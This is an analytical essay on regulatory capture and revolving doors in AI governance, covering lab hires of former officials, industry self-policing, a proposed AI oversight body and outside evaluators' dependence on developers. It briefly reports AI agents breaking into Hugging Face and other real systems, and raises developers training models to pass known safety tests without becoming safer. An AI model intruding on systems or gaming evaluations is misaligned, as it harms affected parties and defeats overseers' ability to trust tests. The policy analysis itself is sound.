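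These results differ because the employers had different uses for the knowledge. A bank that avoids a bad loan protects both its shareholders and the public, whereas a contractor that negotiates a higher price gains at the government's expense. In AI, a former government tester could help a developer find dangerous faults before release, which would serve everyone. She could also tell the developer which faults the government tests for, and the developer could then train its model to pass those tests without making it safer.

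Emery and Faccio also found that companies hire more former regulators when rules tighten. After an agency's rules became one standard deviation more restrictive, companies made 10 to 29 per cent more such appointments. If AI companies behave the same way, they will hire more officials when binding rules arrive, as several policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected.

### Outlook

Cultural capture is regulatory capture through identity, status or relationships, with no bargain or expected reward. The legal scholar James Kwak described these three channels in an account of financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Identity leads a regulator to give more weight to people she sees as part of her own group, as a former banker might to bankers. Status leads her to defer to people she considers cleverer, richer or more important than herself. Relationships make her readier to accept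 the views of people she knows socially and less willing to make their lives difficult.

Cultural capture does not require bad faith, which makes it hard to detect. A regulator who comes to agree with a company may have heard a good argument. It is a sign of cultural capture if she would have rejected the same argument from a stranger. A researcher could test for this by giving officials identical memos, attributed to either a company's engineers or a consumer group, and checking whether the attribution changed their decisions.

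*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, tested whether the careers of Australian government nursing home inspectors gave them a captured outlook. The researchers measured how far inspectors identified with the industry, how much they sympathised with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and how tough they were. These were separate traits, so an inspector could identify with the industry and still enforce the rules strictly. Neither a past job in the industry nor the hope of a future one strongly predicted leniency. Makkai and Braithwaite saw capture as depending more on the situation than on the inspector's career.

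Research on other American regulators is divided. Emery and Faccio cite two studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. In 1979, William Gormley found that the arrival of people from the broadcasting industry was associated with decisions that favoured broadcasters. In 1986, Jeffrey Cohen looked at commissioners' later jobs as well as their earlier ones and found that an industry background was unimportant in explaining their votes. Kubic and Toynbee's more recent finding, that some SEC staff from industry examined company accounts less closely, is closer to Gormley's. These studies do not justify assuming that someone from industry will be a soft regulator, though some are.

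A person's outlook matters more when they decide what an agency works on. According to Cox and Thomas, the SEC nearly always promoted its division heads from within until the early 1980s, but by the late 1990s it had begun to recruit more and more of them from the private sector. The likely causes they discuss are a need for outside expertise, the agency's growing politicization, and money. A division head who has spent twenty years defending banks can affect enforcement without doing any bank a favour, if she thinks of certain practices as normal and directs her staff elsewhere. Cox and Thomas present this as a risk, and the change in hiring does not by itself prove that the SEC's agenda became softer.

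Relationships can weaken an agency even when its head behaves properly. Mary Jo White, who led the SEC from 2013 to 2017, had moved back and forth between government and a law firm whose clients included large financial institutions. She had to recuse herself from more than four dozen investigations because they involved her old firm, her former clients or her husband's firm. Cox and Thomas cite a press report that her absence delayed settlements and in at least one case made a lighter punishment possible.

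The jobs that SEC lawyers don't take may also reveal something about their outlook. A lawyer who wants to keep pursuing corporate fraud after leaving the agency could join a plaintiffs' firm and sue companies on behalf of investors. Private class actions recover about as much each year as the SEC does, the work needs similar skills, and the leading firms are very profitable. But Platt's *The Non-Revolving Door* found that none of the enforcement lawyers he identified at the SEC in 2015 had left for this kind of work. None of the enforcement division's middle and senior managers in January 2020 had come from plaintiffs' firms, while 85 per cent had worked for firms that defend companies.

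Platt suggests that SEC lawyers may have adopted the defence bar's low opinion of investor lawsuits, which would be cultural capture. His other explanation is that the most valuable thing lawyers take from the SEC is their contacts there. A defence firm needs to persuade the agency to drop or settle a case, while a firm suing a company in court has less use for those contacts. Platt also found a steady flow of SEC lawyers to firms that represent whistleblowers. Those firms oppose companies too, but they bring their clients' information to the SEC, so contacts at the agency should help them. This flow fits the contacts explanation better than a general sympathy for companies, although SEC lawyers could still dislike class actions in particular.

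An AI testing body could be checked in the same way. If it hired many people from developers and none from the groups that criticise them, its staff might share assumptions that none of them would think to question. This hiring pattern would be a reason to look closely at the body's decisions.

### What AI companies gained from former Trump officials

In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, announced that he was joining OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project describes him as the main drafter of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and notes that he also holds a think-tank fellowship. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) presented the hire as a political gain for a company already better than its rivals at dealing with Washington.

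Ball described the job differently. He told Axios that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and work on OpenAI's policy on advanced AI and its internal governance. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* likewise reports that the team will deal with long-term governance. Both descriptions of the job may be right. Somebody who drafted a government's AI plan can tell a company how officials are likely to react to a proposal and where the company's own rules are inadequate. Ball often publicly criticised both the industry and the government before he joined, so whether he still criticises OpenAI is worth watching.

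A company that hires a well-known former official acquires that person's opponents in government as well as their friends. If OpenAI wanted friendly relations with the administration, hiring Dean Ball therefore had drawbacks as well as benefits. He was due to start on 6 July. On 19 July Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior defence official had publicly mocked his intelligence in an argument about Chinese AI. Axios thought the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny.

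Contacts in this White House could also lose their value quickly. David Sacks had left his post as AI adviser earlier in the year for an advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave. His office was in a dispute with the Treasury over the government's response to AI. Someone who had worked there would know which officials had real influence and what each side wanted, which could help a company even after their colleagues had left.

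Anthropic also recruited from Trump's circle, appointing Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board on 13 February 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). Liddell had coordinated policy on technology and regulation, and had earlier been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said his experience in governance and technology made him right for the board. Because he has held senior jobs in both government and business, outsiders can't tell how much of his value to the company comes from his time at the White House.

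The appointment did not protect Anthropic. Two weeks later, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after a dispute over the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of its models for 18 days. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. The dispute with the Pentagon began months before the order, so it was a hard test of a new board member's influence, but it does show that a prominent former official can't guarantee a company favourable treatment.

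It also shows why companies want people who understand Washington. When a president can cut off a company's government business with one order, advice about how officials think is valuable even if no official ever does the company a favour. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, and its outside lobbyists included Ballard Partners, a firm with links to Trump. Anthropic had already hired several former members of Biden's National Security Council staff. The study of senators' aides would predict this pattern. Biden's former staff still knew about national security after he left office, but a company that wanted contacts in the new administration had to find them elsewhere.

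Some hires have a purpose that the public probably shares. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies. If former intelligence officers make a powerful model harder to steal, the company and the public both benefit, much as they do when a former regulator makes a bank more careful.

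### Interviews and news stories about AI

In 17 interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked how companies influence AI policy. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. The revolving door was not among these four.

The interviews only partly support Kwak's account of cultural capture. Seven experts worried about status. Some described politicians who wanted to be close to fashionable chief executives, and executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date. Relationships mattered too, and one interviewee attributed an executive's influence partly to having many friends. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks. Where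 identity played a role, it mostly involved political party or, in Europe, national loyalty.

Interviews can uncover things that leave no public record, such as private dinners or how a meeting changes after an admired engineer speaks, but they can't show how common those things are or whether they altered a law. The interviewees also saw a prepared table of mechanisms before they said which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was on it. Only two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff. Most of the rest were with academics and people at think tanks or advocacy groups, who may know more about lobbying than about how agencies work internally.

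In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Of the 249 instances they found, 10 involved the revolving door. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the 10, a public official also had a continuing financial stake in a company.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built while discussing capture, and six of these (24 per cent) mentioned the revolving door. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around three international AI summits, and four of these (about 5 per cent) mentioned it. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news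 coverage because nobody had picked those stories as examples of capture.

The categories also left a lot to judgement. Two people read each article separately and recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. In 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another pair of readers might well have produced different numbers.

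The study counts cases reported by journalists, who mostly cover famous people. A former minister who joins an AI company makes the news, but a tester who joins the developer whose model she has just examined probably doesn't. Birhane and colleagues also use "capture mechanism" for activities such as lobbying whether or not they changed policy, and acknowledge that their data can't link these activities to regulatory outcomes. The 10 cases are therefore only possible routes to capture.

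### The case for hiring people who have built AI

The strongest reason to accept some of these risks is that governments know much less about AI than the companies do. Developers decide what to publish about their training data and methods, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers often withhold this information. An official who has never trained a model may not know what to ask for, or may accept an answer that an engineer would recognise as evasive.

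Regulators' ignorance can help an industry as much as their sympathy can. One interviewee recalled that Facebook had allowed advertisers to target housing advertisements by race. The interviewee said that technology companies had broken some long-standing rules for as much as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. On this account, nobody had to influence the regulators. They might have spotted the problem much sooner if they had employed a few people who had built advertising systems.

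But people who bring expertise also tend to bring an outlook. One interviewee thought that technical staff in congressional offices, whose posts companies sometimes fund, made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might be because the staff recognised unworkable proposals, or because they had absorbed the industry's idea of what is reasonable. To tell which, one would have to check whether independent engineers also thought the proposals the staff opposed were unworkable.

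Another interviewee remembered a congressional hearing where former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave lawmakers useful information mixed with points that suited the company, and lawmakers without expertise of their own would have struggled to separate the two. This is an argument for having technical people in government, and a stronger one when companies are hiring away the officials who understand AI. The need for expertise justifies bringing people in from developers, but it does not support moves in the other direction, which leave the government knowing less.

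Governments could look for experts who have never worked for a developer, but there are few of them. Academics who study large models often depend on companies for computing power or money. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of corporate critics at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. Public computing facilities and better government salaries would gradually produce experts with fewer such ties. These experts would still have trouble learning how a developer behaves under pressure to release a model, which former employees have seen for themselves.

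## How a mobile profession can police itself

People who have worked at several AI companies can tell a government what they saw. They could also restrain companies that no regulator can compel, if enough of them carry the same standard from job to job and enforce it on one another. Most of the evidence on when self-policing works comes from the nuclear power and chemical industries, where companies policed one another. In AI there have been letters, resignations and some shared testing.

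### From a shared standard to a lost career

Suppose a researcher works for a developer that includes every failed safety test in the report managers read before a launch. She moves to a second developer and expects the same there. Her new employer has a separate team repeat each test, and she recommends this to friends at her old company. A year later she sees a manager leave three failed tests out of a report. She can challenge him or refuse to work with him. If he later applies to a company where one of her friends works, she can tell that friend why the company shouldn't hire him.

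Self-policing requires people to talk about their employers, which companies have reasons to prevent. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Apple is suing OpenAI and two former Apple employees over confidential hardware plans, and has asked to interview about 40 of its former staff who now work at OpenAI. OpenAI denies the claims. Although the case is not about safety, a researcher who has followed it may hesitate to describe her old employer's test procedures to new colleagues.

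The manager has a financial reason to obey the norm if

chance of detection × share of employers who shun violators × value of the lost career ≥ gain from the breach.

The value of his career is what he would earn in the industry beyond what he could earn outside it. Suppose this is $2 million, hiding the failed tests earns him a $300,000 bonus, and he has a 30 per cent chance of being found out (all invented numbers). If 60 per cent of employers would shun him, his expected loss is $360,000 and he reports the failures, but if only 40 per cent would, it is $240,000 and he hides them. In this example, the norm holds as long as at least half of employers would shun him.

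The norm's strength depends on the chance of detecting a violator multiplied by the share of employers willing to shun him, so neither can make up for the absence of the other. If the chance of detection drops to 0.2, three-quarters of employers must be willing to shun him for the norm to hold. Below 0.15, the norm fails even if every employer would. A company that stops its staff from talking makes detection less likely, so it can defeat the norm without hiring a violator.

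Detection also depends on colleagues who have their own careers to consider. A researcher who reports a manager risks her job, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. If employers are warier of people who report breaches than of people who commit them, she will probably keep quiet.

The formula overstates the norm's strength, because a violator needs only one new job. The mobility that lets honest researchers leave a careless company also helps a careless manager find work elsewhere. Suppose there are five employers and four would shun him. The formula puts his expected loss at $480,000, well above his gain. But if the fifth pays as well as the others, he loses little more than the time it takes to move. Even if the move costs him $500,000 over his career, his expected loss is only $150,000, which is less than he gains by cheating.

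Stockbroking shows signs of this. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, looks for high-risk brokerages partly by checking for ties to brokers from firms that the industry's regulator has expelled. These ties exist because people from an expelled firm can find work at another. Some of them may have done nothing wrong, but an employer that doesn't ask about their conduct at the old firm will also hire those who did.

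### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

American nuclear operators and chemical companies both began policing themselves after a disaster elsewhere in their industry had damaged them all. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect every nuclear plant in the country. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO's work as a surprising success for self-regulation.

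INPO's inspectors include experienced plant operators, some on loan from other utilities. An operator knows which problems a plant is likely to hide, and one who is on loan can take what she learns back to her own plant. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps it from the public, but chief executives hear the results. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear station but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

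A poor grade can also raise what a plant pays for insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power and has a low opinion of federal inspectors, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that American law in effect makes the plants one another's insurers, since they share the cost of a major accident. If he is right, a utility can't avoid the consequences of a poor grade by leaving INPO.

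The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs this system with its authority. INPO has twice passed its private assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Claims Journal's article nevertheless attributes INPO's success to the chief executives and the private reviews rather than to federal authority. But executives who praise their own involvement aren't neutral witnesses, and the threat of federal action may still influence everyone at the meetings, even if the regulator rarely carries it out.

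The evidence for INPO's success has limits. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which can show how pressure among executives worked but can't measure how much safety it produced. Every American plant takes part, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO also didn't prevent serious trouble at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the mid-1990s the NRC was receiving about 50 allegations a year from the plant, and the press reported that employees who raised safety concerns had been harassed.

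In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and in industry polls most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

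Members could set their own targets and judge their own progress. Each year they sent the association a self-assessment signed by the chief executive, and nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had expelled no one for failing to meet the codes when King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution.

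King and Lenox used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they weighted each chemical by how small a spill the law required companies to report. A chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as heavily as one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

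The companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more for their line of business than those that stayed out, and they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was clear when King and Lenox compared members with non-members, but it was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for fixed differences between companies. For that test, they could use data only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to improve its members than that it made them worse.

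This may be partly because members reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole also cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, though members improved no faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection and moral hazard, two problems that would explain the result. Under adverse selection, the worst companies join a scheme because they have the most to gain from its good name. Under moral hazard, companies join and then don't do the work, because nobody checks. Under the enforcement condition, even a very valuable reputation couldn't deter a company from breaking Responsible Care's codes,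 because violations were unlikely to be detected and carried almost no penalty.

Shared reputation can't explain why INPO did better, because the chemical companies also had one. INPO had inspectors who knew what to look for, and a bad report could lead to higher insurance costs or a visit from a regulator with the power to close the plant. It also had fewer companies to watch, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility had little to lose by helping another run its reactor safely. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who understand the industry but don't belong to it.

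The outsiders must be willing to act, and critics doubted that the NRC was. POGO, an American watchdog group, quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused most of his colleagues of "open hostility" to the agency's mission, and an NRC official who complained two years later that the agency had given in to industry pressure. Responsible Care was weak in the 1990s but grew stronger. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described its mandatory compliance and auditing as remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation.

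Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably hurt the rest. But they compete fiercely, so a developer that advises a rival may lose business. Competition law also often restricts the penalties that companies can agree to impose on one another, a problem the chemical association faced too. A formal pact among developers not to hire violators might be unlawful. Individual managers would then have to decide separately whether to shun violators, and they may never learn why an applicant left his last job.

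### What AI workers have done

OpenAI's exit agreements showed how a company can discourage former staff from exposing problems. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI policy, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth, and he eventually kept them. After the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares, and it released most of those employees from the promise.

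This is the clearest case of a worker's protest changing a developer's behaviour. The protest removed a barrier to self-policing but didn't create a norm about how to build AI. The pressure on OpenAI came largely from publicity, since no other company refused to hire the people who had written the agreements.

The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous ways of raising concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other methods fail. These demands amount to a standard, because they are specific enough that an employee could tell when a company had broken them. But the signatories had no means of penalizing a company that refused. All four who still worked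 at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they expected that they, rather than the company, would be penalized. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, though it's hard to know how much the letter contributed.

Public resignations are more costly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, particularly at Google, but after years of work and presumably after receiving their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up everything he had earned in AI.

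But Coxon didn't accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would do in future. Such a warning may be correct and important, but it doesn't identify a violator for other employers to shun. The enforcement condition works by imposing a loss on violators, but here the person who objected bore the loss. His departure would hurt Anthropic beyond the loss of one researcher only if others followed him or refused to join.

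According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether. That made his protest more credible, but he will no longer be able to notice a breach or turn away a bad applicant. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, chose to stay. He publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone in his position can still object to a particular launch. The two men share a fear but drew opposite conclusions about whether to keep working, so it's hard to say what standard their profession would enforce.

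The resignation's effect is uncertain. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that Coxon had called for more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary pause in improving models. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. Coxon may not have caused any of this, because the companies were already under pressure from a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into real computer systems.

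In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Responsible Care had no such detection by informed peers in the 1990s. The exercise gave each company useful information, but the models were already on sale, the companies had not agreed on what would count as failure, and neither faced a penalty for a bad result.

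### An industry body for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent institution for this kind of testing. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for a body that would oversee the most capable AI models much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers and their firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

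Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would set the benchmarks for which models count as "frontier" and would initially consult developers when designing its tests. Later it would write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown.

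Hassabis's proposal would supply much of what AI workers' protests have lacked: a written standard, expert inspectors and eventually a severe penalty. It would do less to stop people from escaping the consequences of misconduct by changing employers. FINRA oversees individual brokers as well as firms, but Hassabis's tests apply to models. He suggests that developers vet key personnel, yet a manager who hid a failed test could still look for work at another company that doesn't ask about it.

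Many of the people such a body would oversee liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Their support could mean the plan is workable or that they expect it to be mild. Amodei wanted something tougher, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

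Critics object that the companies could capture the body, and they point to FINRA. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. That count may be too high, because SLCG's clients sue over such matters and a brokerage that looks bad on public data may have a defence. But Bennett's complaint describes a failure of the enforcement condition, where the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the rules.

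The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that Hassabis avoids the charge of regulatory capture because he would exempt startups and academics whose models fall below the frontier. That exemption addresses the fear that large companies will use rules to hold back small rivals, but not the fear of weak rules, which was more common among the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

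In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former officials and policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to rate their bonds and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They note that FINRA tries to protect itself by giving public members a majority on its board. But a majority may not be enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest and gradually move towards the industry's view.

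Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment, and research institutes and civil-society groups do the testing. Companies would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluation to become a career in itself rather than a step towards a job at a developer. A tester who expects to stay in evaluation has more to lose from a lenient report, because her next employer will probably be able to recognise it.

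Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety nonprofit, objected to starting with voluntary rules. He told Fortune that he understood the practical argument for doing so, but wanted a clear timetable for making the rules compulsory and independent audits of whether companies had met them. The nuclear industry's experience supports his view, because a regulator backed INPO from the beginning. The Trump administration considered a plan for the SEC to supervise the new AI body. The SEC would be an outsider, but its expertise is in securities, so it might struggle to tell a thorough test of an AI model from a shallow one.

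That plan became a draft executive order, which then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia instead signed a one-page White House accord. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists four layers of control: systems to monitor the models, an internal team to check those systems, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing".

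The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Auditors could make breaches much easier to detect, particularly if they work as embedded evaluators with continuing access to staff and systems. But each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the committee ignores a bad report, the accord gives the other five signatories no way to penalize the company.

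## Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Developers mostly chose their own outside testers even before the White House accord, because nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it. An evaluator therefore needs the goodwill of the company it is judging, even if it takes none of the company's money. There is little evidence on whether this dependence softens evaluators' findings, but credit rating, auditing, nuclear power, banking and aviation have all had examiners in a similar position.

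### How an outside evaluation comes about

A developer usually invites an evaluator to test a model before release, or to investigate after something goes wrong. They agree on what the evaluator will examine, and the evaluator promises to keep the company's secrets. The developer provides the model and sometimes internal documents and interviews with staff. The evaluator runs its tests and drafts a report, and the company reads the draft and removes confidential information before publication.

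METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, is the best-known evaluator. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, of which 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission because their Chinese developers publish the files needed to run them.

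The investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates how much the developer controls. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

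The researchers also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting, editing and redacting. METR similarly acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had offered several companies in a pilot study a "silent exit option", partly because its work relies on strong relationships with companies.

An evaluator can therefore soften a report even if it isn't hoping for money or a job. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it expects to review a developer ten more times, and that a blunt report would raise the chance of losing all ten reviews by 10 percentage points. On average, a blunt report would then lose the evaluator one future review. If the evaluator thinks the public would learn more from that review than from the blunter wording, it will choose the milder wording. The evaluator would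 not face this risk if the law required the developer to let evaluators in.

### Where evaluators get their money and staff

METR relies on donations. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, though the companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. Its other funders include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That much money lets METR risk offending a developer, but it still needs the developer to grant access before it can test the next model.

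Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, charges for its work. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. A developer therefore can't pay for a particular verdict, but Apollo may still hope to be hired again. It has other income, including a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research general support*). In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). If developers buy those products, Apollo will have more to lose from a harsh report.

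Irregular is a commercial security company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and millions of dollars in annual revenue. OpenAI has cited Irregular's tests in the safety documents for three models, and Irregular has co-written a paper with Anthropic on secure computing. Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* presents the company's work inside the leading developers as a reason to invest. Sequoia also invests in OpenAI, so it gains when a company that Irregular tests does well. None of this shows that Irregular has softened a result. But a company whose value to investors depends on access to a few developers has a stronger reason to keep them happy than a nonprofit with financial reserves.

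All three organisations need people who understand how developers build their models, and most such people work for developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, writes that METR has to compete directly with the companies for staff. Tom Cunningham, an economist on METR's technical staff, also came from OpenAI. Former employees may still own shares in their old company. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating, while METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Apollo's published rules don't mention staff who are applying for jobs at developers.

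Some evaluators' staff go on to work for developers, though there appears to be no count of how many. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, had two lead authors, Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute. By the autumn of 2026 both worked at OpenAI, where Korbak was the technical contact for the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack.

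OpenAI fired both men and a third employee in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them for how they had communicated with evaluators, which the company disputes. People who move from an evaluator to a developer could help their former colleagues learn what to ask for. If Balesni and Korbak are right, a developer can stop this by firing them. If OpenAI is right, it was protecting sensitive information, but Balesni says the firings have left his former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to talk to outsiders.

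### Rating analysts and company auditors

Analysts at credit-rating agencies sometimes leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers relative to the other agencies' ratings. They didn't do this for other companies they rated, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation.

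Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) also found a benefit. She studied Moody's analysts who rated bundles of loans sold by investment banks. Those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar products, which suggests that banks hired for skill. But they lost this advantage when rating products from the bank that later hired them. Like the patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study, they did good work except where a likely employer had a stake in the result.

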